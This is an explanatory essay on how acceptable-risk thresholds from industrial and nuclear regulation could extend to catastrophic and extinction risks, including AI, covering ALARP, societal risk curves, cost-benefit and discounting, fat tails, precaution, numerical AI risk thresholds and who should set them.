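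Between those levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a safeguard would prevent one death over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values that at £2 million, the operator could not refuse it merely because it costs £3 million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that critics find the rule vague and blame it for stifling innovation.

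People accept more risk when they choose it. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, mountaineers run a yearly risk of about one in 100, while Dutch policy caps the risk for people in homes or schools near a new factory at one in a million.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its reactor safety goals relative to other dangers. One goal is that the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 a year, the limit is one in 2 million a year. *Affirmative safety* (2024) warns against misreading the 0.1% as the chance of a fatal accident. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer risk.

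Limits on individual risk ignore how many people would die together. If an experiment had a one in a million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's chance of dying from it would also be one in a million per year, which is at the edge of what the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards as broadly acceptable.

Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the chance that a single accident kills many people. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from the risk at Canvey Island, a group of industrial sites on the Thames. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

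Dutch authorities use a curve for industrial sites, which limits the yearly probability of an accident with at least *n* deaths:

*P*(*n* or more deaths) ≤ *C* / *n*^*α*, where *C* = 0.001 and *α* = 2

Accidents that kill ten or more people may therefore happen at a plant at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. Because *α* is 2, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer, rather than the ten times rarer it would have to be if *α* were 1. The limit is stricter because the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. American nuclear advisers proposed a milder adjustment in 1980, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. They gave early deaths an exponent of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about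 4,000.

### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

For an accident that kills everyone, the Dutch formula gives:

0.001 / 8,000,000,000² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

This is once in 64 billion trillion years, or more than four trillion times the age of the universe. Other conventional limits also give very small numbers.

| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
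| Dutch curve, *α* = 2 | 1 in 6 × 10²² a year |
| Dutch curve, but with *α* = 1 | 1 in 8 × 10¹² a year |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extended with *α* = 1 | 1 in 8 × 10¹¹ a year |
| British radiation policy, extended by Kent | Well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year |
| The same, counting future generations | Well below 1 in 10²² a year |
| Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million in total |

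Kent started from a British rule for nuclear waste, which in effect forbids more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The world's population is over a billion times larger than five, so the acceptable yearly probability of killing everyone should be at least a billion times smaller.

Compton, a physicist who helped to lead the American bomb project, was far more permissive. An interviewer reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Given the world's population at the time of the tests, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had invented the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

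Nobody could show that an activity meets the Dutch limit. Under the 3/*n* rule for clean records, showing this would take about 2 × 10²³ years without a catastrophe, and the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old. A calculation from physics would not be enough either, because it might contain a mistake. If the calculation had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below about one in 60 billion billion to meet the limit.

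The curve was also never meant for judging catastrophic risks. Dutch authorities use it for single facilities and can allow a plant to exceed it if they give reasons. HSE warns that its own criteria may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

A more achievable standard would compare a new risk with existing natural risks. Kent cites an estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Some people argue that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is much smaller than that. But such risks add up. If 100 projects each posed a tenth of the asteroid risk, together they would pose ten times that risk.

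### Expected deaths and future generations

Another approach is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. Kent applied this to the RHIC collider, for which physicists had calculated a risk of at most two in 100 million over ten years. With 6 billion people alive at the time, the expected toll was at most 120 deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and argues that the upper limit on the risk was not reassuring enough by itself. The physicist who led CERN's safety panel called the multiplication "absurd", but without it there is no obvious way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with an ordinary accident.

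Cost-benefit analysis also compares the cost of reducing a risk with the monetary value of the lives saved. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of extinction by one in 10 million. That saves an expected 800 of the 8 billion people alive. If the government values each life saved at $10 million, the benefit is $8 billion, so the programme is worth the money. It would still break even if it reduced the risk by only one in 80 million.

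If future generations are counted, the programme needs a far smaller reduction in risk to break even. Kent supposes that 10 billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the programme would break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by one in 10¹⁵.

Economists usually give later benefits less weight, and the discount rate they use can matter more than the size of the risk. Kent's assumptions imply 100 million births a year. All future generations together would then count for as much as about 3.3 billion people today at a discount rate of 3% a year, or 100 billion at 0.1%.

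Kent sees no good reason to value an unknown person alive today above an unknown person in the future, and the British radiation guidelines are meant to give future people at least as much protection as people living now. But it is unclear who is harmed when people never come to exist. Kent accepts that the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks killing everybody would be hardly worse than killing almost everybody.

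### When the expected loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis assumes that the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this assumption can fail when uncertainty is heavy-tailed.

Suppose each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster 100 times rarer. If the smallest disasters add 1 to the expected loss, the next size up adds 0.1, the next 0.01, and so on, for a total of about 1.1. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times rarer, successive sizes add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

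Weitzman argued that lack of knowledge can itself create a fat tail. Analysts who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data have to allow for the true spread being wider. Even if the outcomes follow a normal curve, this uncertainty makes the probability of extremes in the forecast fall much more slowly, like a power law. More data makes the tail thinner but doesn't remove it.

The result also depends on how economists value losses. They commonly assume that losing a dollar hurts more as people get poorer, with no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. Among the worst outcomes, the harm then grows faster than the probability falls, so the average harm is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to make such a disaster slightly less likely.

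William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result depends on both fat tails and strong risk aversion. If the harm has any maximum, the expected loss is finite. The number of deaths has a maximum, since no disaster can kill more people than exist.

Setting a maximum doesn't make the estimate reliable, though. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, the largest disaster the analyst allows always accounts for just over half of the total. The answer therefore depends mainly on the severity and probability of the worst case, and records of past disasters provide the least evidence about these. Weitzman's theorem is a good reason to distrust an analysis that leaves out the worst cases, but it gives little support for unlimited spending on protection.

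### Ruin and the costs of precaution

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who studies extreme events, argued with several colleagues in 2014 that decisions should not be based on average outcomes when a loss is permanent. For example, a bet might have a 99% chance of increasing your wealth by 5% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. On average, each round increases wealth by about 4%. But someone who stakes everything 500 times has only a 0.7% chance of having anything left.

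Taleb and colleagues would apply strict precaution only to harms that could spread worldwide and be irreversible, and would require anyone proposing an activity that might cause such harm to show that it is safe. HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood".

The argument is strongest for risks that continue or recur. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, while at one in a million a year it would have a 99.9% chance. This is a strong reason to reduce the total risk over time, but it doesn't establish that a single exposure to a tiny risk is unacceptable, and no policy can reduce the total to zero.

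Precaution can also cause deaths. The American nuclear advisers reported in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. Their goal for a reactor was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity. Replacing reactors that met this goal with coal plants would have killed more people on average, though not in a sudden disaster. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, assessors subtract from a safety measure's benefits any risk it shifts to other people.

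New technology may also prevent catastrophes, as telescopes and vaccines can. Kent accepts that collider research might one day lead to a discovery that saves many lives, though it might equally lead to unforeseen harm. Critics say that limits as strict as Kent's would halt progress. Kent replies that nobody has shown this, and that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could almost certainly have lowered the upper bound on RHIC's risk.

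AI's possible benefits are large enough to affect how much risk is acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a government acting for everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. The acceptable risk rises with the growth rate and falls sharply with risk aversion.

Suppose AI will either make everyone ten times richer or kill everyone, and people value a year of life at five times their yearly income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), people should accept up to a 32% chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer, with a coefficient of 3, they should accept at most 9%.

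Both figures come from comparing taking the gamble with never taking it, but people could also wait. Suppose the risk is 20% now, and ten years of safety research would halve it. Even the people who would accept a 32% risk should prefer to wait if they expect to live at least another 22 years.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering. He thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than investigating it needlessly.

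Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the risk from AI. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is 38,000 times higher. Price's limit is lenient if risks are compared by expected deaths. If a serious accident kills 100 people, an event that could kill 8 billion would need a probability of one in 800 trillion to match the expected deaths from a single flight.

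Taken too far, the principle leads to a problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a number so large that the expected deaths seem to outweigh the money.

One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. But a million separate risks of one in a billion add up to about 0.1%, and this rule would ignore them all. Another is to cap how bad an outcome can be counted as, which is also not very satisfying, because beyond some point further deaths wouldn't matter.

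Price replies that any practical answer must rely on the experts who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for AI if those estimates are even roughly right, but the problem remains for dangers such as a disaster at RHIC, whose probability had a calculated limit of two in a billion a year. Investigating a risk usually costs little, so a remote possibility can justify an investigation much more easily than a ban on the activity.

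### Numerical thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. A risk threshold instead specifies the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, but relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions because they are easier to test.

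Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, AI can raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 20,000 to stay within that limit. Experts would then estimate which test results correspond to that much help, and the developer would add safeguards before a model reached those results.

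This approach measures different dangers in the same unit, so a company would not accidentally be strict about cyberattacks and lax about weapons. It also sets the acceptable level of risk before the company knows whether its model will exceed it. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. For example, the NASA managers' estimate of the Shuttle's risk would have met a threshold 1,000 times stricter than the engineers' estimate could. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds.

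At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that the thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe a concern but are hard to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how to replace such wording with probabilities calculated from a Bayesian network. These probabilities could be used to trigger an audit or a pause.

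Many companies also measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed when the baseline shifts. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6.

### Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

People who disagree about a probability may still agree on what to do. In robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them.

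Suppose a government can allow a new technology freely, allow it with safeguards, or ban it. The scores below are invented and combine benefits and harms.

| Option | Danger is negligible | Danger is moderate | Danger is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow freely | 100 | 20 | −500 | 500 |
| Allow with safeguards | 85 | 60 | −50 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. A ban would cause the most regret if the danger proved negligible, because it would give up 100 points. Safeguards never score far below the best option, so their largest regret is the smallest of the three. They also have the highest expected score for anyone who puts the chance of severe danger between 4% and 50%. People whose risk estimates differ more than tenfold could therefore support the same policy.

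The result still depends on the scores. If safeguards left a loss of 150 in the severe case instead of 50, a ban would have the smallest regret. When one possible future is extinction, a rule based on the worst regret may simply favour whichever option does best in that future.

Planners can also agree in advance on what would make them change course. The plan for protecting London from tidal floods, for example, ties decisions about raising or replacing defences to how fast the sea rises. This works if the warning comes early enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that the suitability of such methods for AI is largely untested, and an AI model's abilities could change much faster than sea levels.

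### Whose values count

Someone has to choose the scores, the discount rate and the acceptable level of risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, objected in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group of researchers was making these choices. They argued that the field had developed around a "techno-utopian" view, in which humanity's potential lies in advanced technology and vast numbers of future people. Someone with this view might treat a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, while others might be content with it. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to include a wider range of views and to give the public a say in decisions about risk.

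Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a related complaint about AI companies and safety organisations. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. They argue that AI technologists use talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and to weaken safety standards for military systems. The charge of weakening standards applies more to the race to adopt AI than to concern about extinction, because that concern has led many researchers to ask for stricter limits.

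Defenders of existential risk research reply that its main conclusions don't depend on a techno-utopian view. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only people alive today. In the example above, reducing the risk by one in 10 million was worth $8 billion without counting future people. This is a good answer for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is weaker for the "loss of humanity's potential", because people disagree about what that potential is. It is also weaker for very small risks, where the result depends on the value given to future lives.

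Another reply is that the public is poorly placed to judge remote probabilities. This is supported by the survey in which a change of format altered people's estimates of the probability of extinction about a millionfold. But people can say how much danger they would accept for a given benefit without estimating the danger themselves. At Canvey Island, specialists assessed the risk, and ministers answerable to Parliament decided whether it was tolerable. A national parliament would represent only some of the people exposed to a global risk.
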